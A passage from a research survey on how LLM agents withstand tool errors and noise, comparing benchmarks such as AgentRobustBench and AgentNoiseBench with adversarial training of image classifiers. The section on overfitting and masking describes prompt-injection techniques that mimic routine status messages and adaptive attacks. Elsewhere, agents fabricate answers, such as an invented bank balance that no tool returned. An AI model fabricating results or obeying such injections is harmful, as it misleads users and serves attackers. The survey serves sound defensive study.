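Zhou and colleagues left runtime errors out of training partly for practical reasons. The other perturbations are edits to a fixed prompt, but a runtime error has to be returned in response to the model's own call, and ToolRL's training setup doesn't support that. They expected no improvement on these errors.

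The table shows accuracy for the original model, the public ToolRL model trained on clean data, and the two new versions.

| Model | No perturbation | Observation | Action | Metadata | Runtime errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Clean training | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Half perturbed | 65.8% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| Fully perturbed | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

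Zhou and colleagues focus on the gap between accuracy on clean tasks and accuracy under each group of perturbations. For runtime errors, this gap is 31.5 points after clean training and 23.1 points after fully perturbed training, about 27% smaller. Fully perturbed training did not reduce accuracy on clean tasks, unlike most adversarial training of image classifiers.

The half-perturbed model comes from a separate training run and has almost the same gap, 23.2 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, both new models are compared with a single clean-trained model that another team released. If that model came from an unusually bad run, both new ones would look better than they should.

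Accuracy on the action group hardly changed, even though the training included all six of its types. The model therefore improved more on a group it had never trained on than on this one. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a 3B model is too small to tell apart tools with the same name.

The 27% figure is not a transfer share, because nobody trained a comparison model on runtime errors. If such training had closed the whole gap, the share would be 8.9 / 31.5, or about 0.28. Direct training would probably close only part of the gap, which would make the true share higher.

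### Withholding metadata perturbations

An appendix reports a second test that does allow the calculation. Zhou and colleagues trained two more 3B models, one on observation and action perturbations and the other on those plus metadata perturbations. Each model had 1,881 distinct samples, repeated to make 3,905, and the same training settings. Accuracy on metadata perturbations was 18.8% for the clean-trained model, 23.0% for the model that had not trained on them and 30.3% for the one that had:

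$$\text{transfer share} = \frac{23.0 - 18.8}{30.3 - 18.8} = \frac{4.2}{11.5} \approx 0.37$$

This share is near the top of the 0.2 to 0.4 range for L-infinity-trained classifiers facing unfamiliar attacks, but it is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.2-point gain runs from 1.6 to 6.8, so the share could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.59 even if the 11.5 is exact. The interval also does not account for variation between training runs.

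Calculating the share from the gaps instead of the accuracies gives 6.2 / 10.5, or about 0.59, but this is misleading. The model that hadn't trained on metadata perturbations was 2 points less accurate on clean tasks than the clean-trained model, and that alone narrowed its gap by 2 points. The relative scores in the OpenAgent study have the same problem.

The withheld group was also fairly similar to one in training. Action and metadata perturbations both place a similar-looking tool beside the correct one, so a model trained on action perturbations has practised looking beyond a tool's name. Mintun and colleagues' results for image corruptions suggest that such similarity helps transfer.

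Two of the six metadata types may also be unfair. They add a copy of the correct tool under an abbreviated name and accept only a call to the copy. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the benchmark marks a call to the original capital-lookup tool as wrong, though nothing in the request favors the abbreviated one. None of the 21 models scored above 22% on either type. On the other four types, average accuracy rose from 27.5% after clean training to 44.1% after fully perturbed training, so the improvement doesn't depend on these two types.

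### Comparison with the untuned model

The improvement on runtime errors looks much smaller when measured from the untuned model. The untuned model's gap was 23.7 points, only 0.6 points wider than the gap after fully perturbed training. Clean training widened the gap by almost 8 points, so most of perturbed training's improvement over clean training comes from avoiding that increase.

The new model did somewhat better on accuracy. Under runtime errors, it scored 8.9 points higher than the clean-trained model, but clean training had lowered accuracy by about 4.8 points, so the gain over the untuned model was 4.1. The new model was also 3.5 points more accurate on clean tasks, so much of that gain may come from better tool use in general. Zhou and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison.

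ToolRL's two other clean-trained models show the same pattern:

| Starting model | Clean tasks, before and after training | Runtime errors, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.3% → 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data did far more damage, leaving the 3B Qwen model with 59.8% accuracy on clean tasks but only about 2% under runtime errors. This result resembles that of the supervised OpenAgent model, which often ignored what its tools returned.

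Clean training doesn't always have this effect. MUA-RL trains models by reinforcement learning in longer conversations with simulated users. Under runtime errors, its 8B model scored 44.9%, compared with 38.0% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Its 32B model also beat its ordinary counterpart, but its 14B model did worse, scoring 42.6% against 49.8%. The harm to the ToolRL models may therefore come partly from training on isolated calls, where nothing that happens after the call matters.

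### More retries, and slightly better ones

Zhou and colleagues think the new model recovers more often because it has learned to retry more persistently. They sorted the failures into wrong calls and replies with no tool call at all. With 199 tasks and six errors, there are 1,194 cases:

| Response after the error | Clean training | Fully perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
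| No call | 380 | 240 |

The new model made a call in 954 cases, up from 814, and 52% of its calls were correct, up from 47%. If that share had stayed at 47%, the extra calls would have produced about 66 of the 106 additional successes. More frequent calling explains roughly three fifths of the improvement, and more accurate calls explain the rest.

The 34 additional wrong calls don't necessarily show that the model retries recklessly. The clean-trained model fails 72 of the 199 tasks even when no error occurs. If it failed the same tasks after every type of error, it would fail 432 times, close to the 428 wrong calls in the table. Many of the wrong calls may therefore be on tasks that the model can't do. If so, most of the loss from runtime errors would come from giving up, which fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation.

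It is less clear why training on confusing prompts would encourage retries. The model may have learned to make a call even when something in its input looks wrong. Alternatively, clean training may have taught the model to give up, and varied training may have interfered with this. Counts of omitted calls for the untuned model would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues report them only for the two trained models.

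They also tested persistence more directly by repeating a timeout up to three times. The clean-trained model's accuracy fell from 47.7% with one timeout to 14.6% with repeated timeouts. They did not run this test on the new models, so the evidence so far shows that perturbed training makes a first retry more likely, but not that the model will keep trying.

### Errors that a retry shouldn't fix

The benchmark gives full credit for a correct call after any of the six errors, as if the problem had gone away. That is reasonable for a brief server failure. But after an error for invalid or expired credentials, sending the same ones again is usually pointless, and asking the user for new ones would be sensible. Retrying immediately after a rate limit error is also likely to fail.

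| Error | Untuned | Clean training | Fully perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Invalid credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Wrong response format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the study, scored above 60% after timeouts, server errors and unreadable responses, but only 7.0% after rate limits and 9.5% after invalid credentials. These two low scores may partly reflect a capable model correctly avoiding an immediate retry, which is the wrong response to either error.

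Leaving out these two errors also changes the comparison with the untuned model. Average accuracy on the other four is 46.0% for the untuned model, 44.1% after clean training and 51.6% after fully perturbed training. On these four errors, clean training does little harm, and most of the perturbed-trained model's advantage over the clean-trained one is a gain over the untuned model. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so this breakdown is only suggestive.

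Retrying can also cause damage that the benchmark doesn't measure. A booking tool might time out after taking a payment, and a second call could then pay twice. Each benchmark task is a single request with at most one error, so a bad retry has no later consequences. Zhou and colleagues leave longer tasks and larger models for future work.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) separates three situations after a tool failure: the original approach can still work, the agent has to switch to another one, or nothing will work. AgentRobustBench scores all six of its errors as if the original approach can still work. *Bench2Robust* reports that, on retail tasks kept out of training, reinforcement learning improved robustness by 6.3 points, structured recovery information supplied during the task improved it by 16.8, and the two together improved it by 20.7. Testing on new tasks is different from testing on a family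 of faults withheld from training.

A habit of retrying doesn't help an agent that doesn't notice anything is wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tests agents with nine types of fault in a realistic computing environment and finds that they produce false answers when they accept faulty data the first time they see it, before any retry. The travel agent that receives fares for the wrong date would fail this way. Every runtime error in AgentRobustBench is explicit, and Zhou and colleagues list plausible but incorrect results among the perturbations they might add later.

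The scoring can also miss made-up answers. In the clean version of the bank-balance example, the model wrote the correct call and then told the user the balance was $1,000, although no tool had returned a result. It received full marks because the scorer checks only the call.

Zhou and colleagues suggest adding error responses to reinforcement learning and rewarding good retries. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) already simulates tool errors during training, so that the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Such training may well improve recovery from runtime errors, but researchers could then no longer use those errors to test transfer.

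## Agents trained on recorded tool failures

Zhou and colleagues kept runtime errors out of training to test whether the training transferred to them. But a developer preparing an agent for real use wants the training set to cover as many kinds of failure as possible. One way to build such a set is to record the errors that existing tools return and inject them. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Agent-Reflex* with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

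### From error logs to training tasks

Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, of which 24,510 were errors. A language model sorted the errors into eight families. The table gives each family's share and the recovery that Dong and colleagues recommend. Some errors belong to more than one family, so each share is a fraction of all matches between errors and families, not of all errors.

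| Family | Share | Recommended recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Wait and retry, then switch to another service |
| No permission | 17.9% | Refresh the credentials or ask for access |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether the first call took effect, then retry |
| Missing resource | 10.5% | Search for the right identifier |
| Invalid argument | 10.2% | Correct the call |
| General execution error | 8.3% | Inspect the result before choosing |
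| Rate limit | 4.5% | Wait, or combine requests |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat it as temporary |

Only some of these errors call for repeating the same call, whereas AgentRobustBench gave full credit for a retry after every error.

The team then built 557 simulated services modelled on popular real ones, each with a database, working tools and 60 tasks. They replaced each tool result with an error 20% of the time, choosing among the eight families with equal probability. The training faults are therefore of the same kinds as those in the logs, but not in the same proportions. Network failures, which are very rare in the logs, appear in training about as often as server failures.

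Nine models attempted the tasks. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for a hotel-booking service is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment.

Qwen3-8B then tried again with the relevant rule in its prompt, starting either just before its first mistake or from the beginning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts with the rule deleted from the prompt, since the finished agent works without the rules. In a third set of examples, a simulated user corrected the agent partway through. Reinforcement learning followed, with eight attempts at each task, two of them with injected faults. An additional training signal favoured words that would be more likely with the rule in the prompt, much as PIPETTE favoured words that became more likely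 after a warning.

### Noise tuned against another agent

Dong and colleagues tested the agent on a benchmark that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *AgentNoiseBench*. It adds noise to existing benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, which covers customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. A language model G rewrites either the user's messages or the tools' results. Wang and colleagues adjusted its instructions θ to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, o3, while keeping every task solvable:

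$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \text{damage}\left(A_{\text{ref}},\, G(x;\theta)\right) \quad \text{subject to } G(x;\theta) \text{ being solvable}$$

Here x is the original message or result and A_ref is the reference agent. Wang and colleagues then froze the instructions and used them for every model. The noise should therefore be harder to handle than random faults but easier than an adaptive attack, as adversarial images made for one classifier are when tried on another. But the search may not have been very effective. Under tool noise, o3 kept 81% of its τ² score, the highest share of any model in the study.

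GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% on the same test, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 73% to 57%. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. But in their τ² results, models that reason before acting kept an average of 69% of their scores under tool noise, compared with 62% for the others.

In noisy runs, the benchmark counts an attempt as a success only if the final result is right and every step is valid. An agent that relies on a false result and then corrects itself can therefore score zero, even though the user got what they asked for.

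### A larger loss and a larger share kept

The table gives success rates with and without tool noise. EnvScaler uses the same base model. Some of the same researchers trained it earlier in many simulated environments, without this emphasis on recovering from failures.

| Tasks and agent | Clean | Tool noise | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ², Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.1% | 12.1 | 54% |
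| τ², EnvScaler | 37.9% | 20.8% | 17.1 | 55% |
| τ², Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 38.4% | 23.7 | 62% |
| Vita, Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 3.3% | 8.1 | 29% |
| Vita, EnvScaler | 15.8% | 5.0% | 10.8 | 32% |
| Vita, Agent-Reflex | 17.5% | 9.4% | 8.1 | 54% |

On τ², Agent-Reflex loses almost twice as many points as the untrained model but keeps a larger share of its clean performance. The absolute loss measures how many more tasks an agent fails because of noise, which is about 24 in every 100 for Agent-Reflex. But absolute loss makes weak agents look robust, because the untrained model scored only 26 points without noise and couldn't lose more than that. If training doubled an agent's success rate with and without noise, the points lost would double too.

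The share of clean performance kept under noise corrects for this, but like the OpenAgent scores, it can improve simply because clean performance falls. A developer needs both figures and the success rate under noise.

If Agent-Reflex had kept only 54% of its clean τ² score under tool noise, as the untrained model did, it would have scored about 33.4%. Better general performance therefore accounts for about 19 of the 24 points gained, and keeping a larger share of the clean score accounts for about 5. On Vita, general performance accounts for about 2 points and keeping a larger share for about 4, but success rates there are so low that these estimates depend on few tasks.

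The results on τ² are less favourable for user noise. The untrained model scored 26.2% with or without the noise, while Agent-Reflex's score fell from 62.1% without it to 53.4% with it. Training made the agent much better at the noisy tasks but also more sensitive to the noise by both measures.

All these losses are probably somewhat overstated. Clean runs are scored by each benchmark's ordinary rules, while noisy runs are also required to have only valid steps. An agent that takes some invalid steps even without noise would therefore appear to lose performance because of the noise.

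### How much of the noise was new

Dong and colleagues describe the noise in AgentNoiseBench as unseen. They designed their faults without consulting the benchmark and injected them in different environments by a different method. They also checked for near-copies of the benchmark's instructions and tool descriptions, and kept test answers away from the models that prepared the training data. These precautions make it unlikely that the agent had memorised the test tasks, but they don't show that every fault family was new.

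AgentNoiseBench has five types of tool noise: execution failures, incomplete results, wrong facts, misleading content and irrelevant detail. Execution failures, the most damaging type according to Wang and colleagues, include unavailable services and server errors. The agent had trained on both of these, although with different wording and in different places. The other four types look like ordinary results, unlike any of the errors injected in training.

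Some of the recorded errors may also have come from tools similar to those in the test. The errors came from nine benchmarks, including τ³-Bench, which appears to be a successor to τ²-Bench and shares its code repository. Dong and colleagues took only error messages from it, not tasks.

The recovery rules make the distinction between seen and unseen perturbations even less clear. Several are warnings against treating a partial list as complete or carrying on when an important result is missing. These help prepare the agent for incomplete results, even though the injected faults never shorten a result. The simulated users also gave ambiguous and deliberately wrong advice, so some of the user noise was familiar too.

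An appendix divides the noise more finely, into seven tool types and six user types, with 165 tasks for each. Agent-Reflex outperformed both Qwen3-8B and EnvScaler on all thirteen. Among the tool types, its lead over both was statistically clear only for misleading content and incomplete results, neither of which was in the injected families. On four kinds of explicit failure, which are closest to the training faults, it improved on Qwen3-8B by similar amounts but had no clear lead over EnvScaler.

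One would expect the opposite from an agent that had learned only its training faults. However, the leads varied in size. On a scale where 10 is the average of the three agents, Agent-Reflex scored 13.9 on misleading content but only 10.9 on incomplete results.

These results suggest some transfer to new families, but the injected errors may not be the cause. Dong and colleagues removed other parts of the method one at a time. Leaving out the examples that restart just before a mistake lowered the average τ² score under noise the most, from 45.9% to 41.3%. They didn't report a version trained throughout without injected faults, or one trained directly on misleading content, so a transfer share can't be calculated.

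### A comparison with noise-free training

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has a better control. Its method, NoisyAgent, uses reinforcement learning in simulated environments where a language model makes some users unclear and some tool results unreliable. For the control, the same models were trained with the same algorithm but no noise. The table averages the paper's Qwen3-8B results over the three τ² domains. The noisy scores are for all of AgentNoiseBench, not just tool noise.

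| Agent | Clean | Noise | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.3% | 22.7% | 5.6 | 80% |
| Trained without noise | 41.0% | 32.9% | 8.1 | 80% |
| NoisyAgent | 42.8% | 37.6% | 5.2 | 88% |

Training without noise made the agent more capable but didn't change the share of its clean score that it kept under noise, so it lost more points. Training with noise reduced the drop, raised the share, and slightly improved clean performance. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the share was 78% after noise-free training and 85% after noisy training.

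However, this is mostly a test of direct training. The agent was trained on tool failures, incomplete results, misleading or incorrect results, and irrelevant detail, which together cover all five types of tool noise in AgentNoiseBench. Several researchers worked on both projects. On the user side, training left out changes of topic and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge, but Chen and colleagues don't report separate scores for those.

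NoisyAgent's training environments and tasks were synthetic and, according to its paper, separate from the benchmark. Dong and colleagues say instead that it trained on the domains used in the test, which would mean that even less of the test was new to the agent.

Which of the two agents is more robust depends on the measure. Averaged over tool and user noise, Agent-Reflex completes more τ² tasks (45.9% versus 37.6%), but NoisyAgent keeps more of its noise-free score (88% versus 74%). The comparison is only approximate because the two teams may have scored the noisy runs differently.

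The model in AgentRobustBench made more tool calls after errors, whereas NoisyAgent made fewer on the noisy retail tasks than it had before training (11.4 per task, down from 13.9). It also wrote about twice as much to the user.

### PALADIN's dictionary of failures

PALADIN, a method by Vuddanti and colleagues, fine-tunes agents on recoveries written by GPT-5 and adds a reference list at run time. When a tool fails, software finds the most similar of more than 55 recorded failures and gives the agent the recovery for that failure. The agent therefore doesn't have to remember everything from training, but the list is less useful if nothing on it resembles the new failure.

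Removing the list shows how much the training achieved alone. The recovery rate is the share of failures from which an agent recovers.

| Model | Before training | Training only | Training and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training accounted for 46% to 68% of each improvement, and the list for the rest. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the recoveries, which could favour agents trained on its examples.

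Vuddanti and colleagues tested generalisation on new task prompts and on errors missing from the list. They say that PALADIN retains 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. They therefore withheld tasks, tools and particular failures, but apparently none of the seven error classes.

It is unclear how well the agents handled even these new errors, because nearly all the rates reported for the generalisation test, including Llama's 79.8% recovery rate, match those from the main test. Vuddanti and colleagues may have obtained the same results twice, or they may have repeated figures from the main test.

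### How often tools should fail in training

Training with more faults exposes an agent to more of what can go wrong, but it also makes successful attempts rarer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, measured this effect on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents use six search tools to plan trips. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with error rates from 0% to 10% per tool call, then tested it with no tool errors.

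Performance stayed fairly stable up to 5%. At 10%, training became slower and less steady, and the final success rate was clearly lower. Wu and colleagues think the agent completed too few plans to learn from.

Errors add up quickly over a long task. The example plans used to prepare the model averaged about nine tool calls. At a 5% error rate per call, 37% of nine-call attempts include at least one error, and at 10%, 61% do. The same rate disrupts long tasks more than short ones, so a single rate can't suit every agent.

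NoisyAgent's results also show harm from too much noise. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Clean | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| No noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, and the agent did worse under noise than one that had never trained with noise. Chen and colleagues avoided this by starting without noise and adding more only when the noise lowered the success rate by less than 5 points. They added noise to at most half of the attempts at any task. Most of the improvement came from keeping some attempts free of noise, and increasing the noise gradually helped a little more.

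Agent-Reflex used a 20% error rate when preparing its fine-tuning data, double the rate that caused harm on TravelPlanner. But its developers kept only tasks where recovery was possible and fine-tuned only on successful attempts, so the model still had examples to learn from. In the later reinforcement learning, only a quarter of the attempts contained faults. Dong and colleagues report that changing this fraction made little difference, but don't say which values they tried.

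Wu and colleagues didn't test their agents with faults, so the agent trained at 10% might have been better at recovering from errors despite its weaker planning. Their only error message was that the tool was not available, but each call failed at random, so trying again would usually have worked. An agent trained this way might learn to ignore the message and keep calling a tool that really is unavailable.

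## Where the comparison between classifiers and agents holds and where it fails

The main cases compare as follows. "Share" means transfer share, the fraction of the gain from direct training that carried over to a family left out of training.

| Case | Trained on | Withheld | Who chose the test disturbance | How much transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, severe noise | Eight distortions | One kind of static | Chance | Share about 0.1 |
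| Image classifier, milder noise | Gaussian noise | Impulse noise | Chance | Share at least about 0.7 |
| ImageNet-UA, best L2 network | L2 attacks | Six other attacks | An algorithm attacking each network | Share about 0.43 |
| ImageNet-UA, hardest L-infinity training | L-infinity attacks | Six other attacks | An algorithm attacking each network | Share about 0.21 |
| KataGo | Known ring attacks | New ring attacks | Opponents trained against the finished program | A quarter to a half of the gain |
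| Robot hand | Wide simulated ranges | Glove, blanket, tied fingers | Researchers, in advance | Hand still worked; no success rates |
| Gemini 2.5 | Injections in emails | Injections in calendar events | Algorithms attacking the new model | Same gain on average; against TAP, 5 points instead of 46 |
| PIPETTE | Varied injections | A new style of injection | Researchers, in advance | Share at least about 0.97 |
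| OpenAgent | Other perturbations | Misleading descriptions | Researchers, in advance | Share 0.32 to 0.57 |
| OpenAgent | Other perturbations | Redirection to another tool | Researchers, in advance | Share 0.21 to 0.26 |
| OpenAgent | Other perturbations | Fatal errors | Researchers, in advance | Share about 0.02 |
| AgentRobustBench | Typos, confusing tool lists | Misleading tool metadata | Researchers, in advance | Share about 0.37 |
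| AgentRobustBench | All groups but one | Runtime errors | Researchers, in advance | Share at least about 0.28 |

The OpenAgent shares for misleading descriptions use training on renamed tools as the direct training, because it gave the largest gain on that test, 35.5 points. Training on changed feedback gave 20.3 points, and training on unsolvable tasks gave 11.5. Training that matched the test more closely would probably give a larger gain than renaming did, which would lower both shares.

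### Why the shares don't form a ranking

The best L2 classifier has a higher share (0.43) than the AgentRobustBench model (0.37), but this doesn't mean that classifiers transfer better, because the two shares have different denominators. On Kang and colleagues' scale, even a network trained directly on the test attack usually scores below 100. The best such scores against L-infinity and L2 attacks were 89.1 and 88.5. If direct training usually gives a score of about 88, the two ImageNet-UA shares rise to about 0.50 and 0.24.

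The starting points also differ. Zhou and colleagues compared their models with one that had already been trained on clean tool-use data. If the baseline is instead the untuned model, which scored 16.2% on misleading metadata, the share rises from 0.37 to about 0.48, calculated as (23.0 − 16.2) / (30.3 − 16.2). A classifier trained from scratch doesn't offer this second baseline, because it can only guess before training.

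ImageNet-UA also reruns its attacks against every network, while the agent benchmarks use the same faults for every model. Reusing faults makes the test easier, which raises the results of both direct training and transfer, so it isn't clear whether the share goes up or down. Sampling error alone means the 0.37 could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.59, a range that includes both ImageNet-UA figures.

The table does show how much the share varies within one field. OpenAgent's share ranges from 0.02 to 0.57 with one base model and twelve tools. Such differences are hard to predict from theory, even for classifiers. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, even when researchers know that a defence resists one attack, they have little understanding of which others it will resist. It is therefore more useful to ask what caused the classifiers' poor transfer and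 whether agents have the same problems.

### Features that help against one family and hurt against another

In Tramèr and Boneh's toy task, no classifier can resist both attacks, because the attacks can turn examples of opposite classes into the same input. Agents can face a similar problem. OpenAgent's changed-feedback training teaches an agent to act on a notice in a tool result, such as a message that the tool is obsolete and another has replaced it. Training against prompt injection teaches an agent to disregard instructions in tool results. An attacker can write a notice that looks exactly like a genuine one.

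Some injection attacks already resemble real redirection notices. He et al. describe two techniques that their red-teaming method found. One announces that the current task is finished and then gives new instructions, and the other presents the attacker's goal as an item on a workflow list. Both imitate routine status messages. He et al. also suspect that supervised training on injections can make an agent refuse a task or abandon a tool call whenever harmless text is phrased as a command. Such an agent would probably ignore a real redirection notice. Neither team trained one agent on both injections and real notices, so we don't know how much learning to resist injections interferes with following real notices.

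The theorem assumes that a classifier must answer from one fixed input, whereas an agent can often collect more evidence. For example, it can check whether the replacement tool is on the list its developer supplied, or ask the user. The agent can avoid the conflict when such a check exists, but is otherwise in the same position as the classifier.

### Overfitting to the training attack

Training classifiers against stronger L-infinity attacks eventually made them less robust to other attacks, which Kang and colleagues attribute to fitting L-infinity distortions too closely. Trained defences against prompt injection seem to have a similar weakness. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that defences such as StruQ and SecAlign learn to separate instructions from data in a way that depends on the injection styles used in training.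 The PIPETTE results are consistent with this, since the variety of attacks mattered more than their number.

For tool faults, the evidence is much thinner. The equivalent of Kang and colleagues' experiment would make the training faults steadily more severe and test each agent on a withheld family. The closest results come from varying how much of the training data contains perturbations:

- Lv and colleagues found that OpenAgent agents did best with 30% altered transcripts. With 40%, the loss on reversed order grew from 9.8% to 11.1%, and the refusal rate after fatal errors fell from 99.6% to 96.4%.
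- In AgentRobustBench, moving from about half perturbed data to all perturbed data left the gap on withheld runtime errors almost unchanged.

Lv and colleagues think that too many altered transcripts give the agent conflicting lessons about finishing tasks and handling problems. But these changes are small, and training on more faults is different from training on more severe ones. Few studies have tested whether harder fault training reduces transfer in agents, and so far there is no sign that it does.

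Agents can also overfit to training in which nothing goes wrong. The supervised model in AgentRobustBench lost almost all of its ability to handle runtime errors after training on clean data. An ordinary classifier starts with little resistance to strong attacks, so a positive transfer share usually means that training created some new robustness. In an agent, it may mean only that varied training preserved an ability that clean training would have destroyed.

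### Masking

Gradient masking in the strict sense doesn't explain the agent results, because most of the attacks on agents don't use gradients. The wider problem, that a defence can look strong because the test is weak, applies to agents too.

An agent can look secure because it has stopped completing tasks. He et al. point out that their basic reward is 0 both for obeying an injection and for giving up, so the agent can't learn from it which decision was wrong. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B finished 29.9% of clean tasks, down from 40.2%, and the strongest test attack still hijacked it on a quarter of the difficult tasks. Measuring task completion reveals this false robustness, much as gradient-free attacks reveal gradient masking in a classifier.

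Weak attacks have the same effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's adaptive attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 with a limit of 25 queries.

### An opponent who searches for what remains

Prompt injection resembles the classifier and Go cases most closely here, because the attacker can keep trying until something works. In the same 2026 paper, the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but 66% when the attacker had the full budget. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 31% to 6%.

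Adversarial training can still make attacks harder to find. After KataGo had trained on ring positions, Wang and colleagues needed about 1,155 more GPU-days to bring their opponent back to a 47% win rate. When KataGo searched much further, at 100,000 visits per move, the opponent won only 17.5% of 40 games. Wang and colleagues thought that far more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But Tseng and colleagues later beat newer networks too, and a human expert could reproduce their attacks, so an attack that takes a lot of compute to find may be easy to reuse.

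No opponent chooses ordinary tool failures, so average performance over a realistic mixture of them is a reasonable measure, and the worst case matters less than it does for classifiers under attack.

Agents will still encounter rare faults even if no one searches for them. If a fault spoils one tool call in 1,000, an agent that handles 100,000 tasks of ten calls each will encounter it in about 1,000 tasks, or 1%. Some apparent failures may also be deliberate. A dishonest shop can return a false price that looks like a database error and choose the price that an agent is least likely to question.

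### What agents can do that classifiers can't

Unlike a classifier, an agent can respond to a fault, see what happens and try something else, which makes some general recovery habits possible. For example, reading each result before choosing the next call helps with a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a redirection notice. Such habits could plausibly explain why, in AgentRobustBench, practice with confusing prompts made a model more likely to retry after runtime errors.

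Classifiers also learn general habits, and these have side effects. Networks trained on noisy images learned to rely less on fine detail, which improved their performance on several corruptions but worsened it on fog. An agent's recovery habit can similarly help with many faults and make others worse.

Agents also start from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text, which probably includes error messages, software manuals and troubleshooting advice. Zhou and colleagues' untuned 3B model made the correct call after 37.1% of runtime errors. A fault can therefore be missing from robustness training without being new to the model. This should help agents, but it makes it hard to tell whether a good result on a withheld fault came from robustness training or from pretraining.

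### Faults without a clear boundary

Researchers can state exactly which images an L-infinity limit allows, so they can search that set for the worst one. Tool faults have no such limit. Zhou and colleagues list 22 types of perturbation in four groups, while Dong and colleagues sort recorded errors into eight families. Neither team claims to cover every fault, so there is no worst case over all faults to measure.

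What counts as unseen also depends on how a study categorizes changes. AgentRobustBench includes a service renaming a parameter and rejecting the old name among its withheld runtime errors. OpenAgent classes a notice that an old value is obsolete as changed feedback, which its agents practise on. Similar changes could therefore count as a new family in one study and a familiar one in the other.

Lv and colleagues point out that a classifier processes each perturbed image separately, while a fault in an agent's task enters its history and influences every later decision. An agent that misreads a request may call the wrong tool, get an irrelevant result and then face a situation that no training example contained, even if the original fault was familiar from training.

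AgentRobustBench avoids the complication by scoring only the turn after the error. Its transfer figures could therefore overstate robustness in longer tasks, where mistakes accumulate, or understate it, because longer tasks give the agent more chances to recover. Zhou and colleagues mention both possibilities.

### Visible and silent faults

Feedback helps only if an agent detects that something is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how much detection depends on an explicit error. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark, in areas such as travel booking, share trading and file management. The models were a reasoning model and an ordinary one from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

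In each faulty run, Kraishan's software injected one fault, usually early in the task. Three kinds produced an error message, namely a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was silent, meaning the call succeeded but the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. The underlying data stayed correct. Of the 1,920 runs, Kraishan analysed the 1,694 that either had no planned fault or reached the planned one.

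A language model that was not told whether there was a fault judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of a sample. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the environment in the same final state as a fault-free run by the same model on the same task. This measure is noisy because even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

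| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state | Same tool called three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Visible errors clearly make agents more likely to notice a problem. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. The difference is just as large between timeouts and wrong values, which is the fairest comparison because the two typically occurred at the same point in a task.

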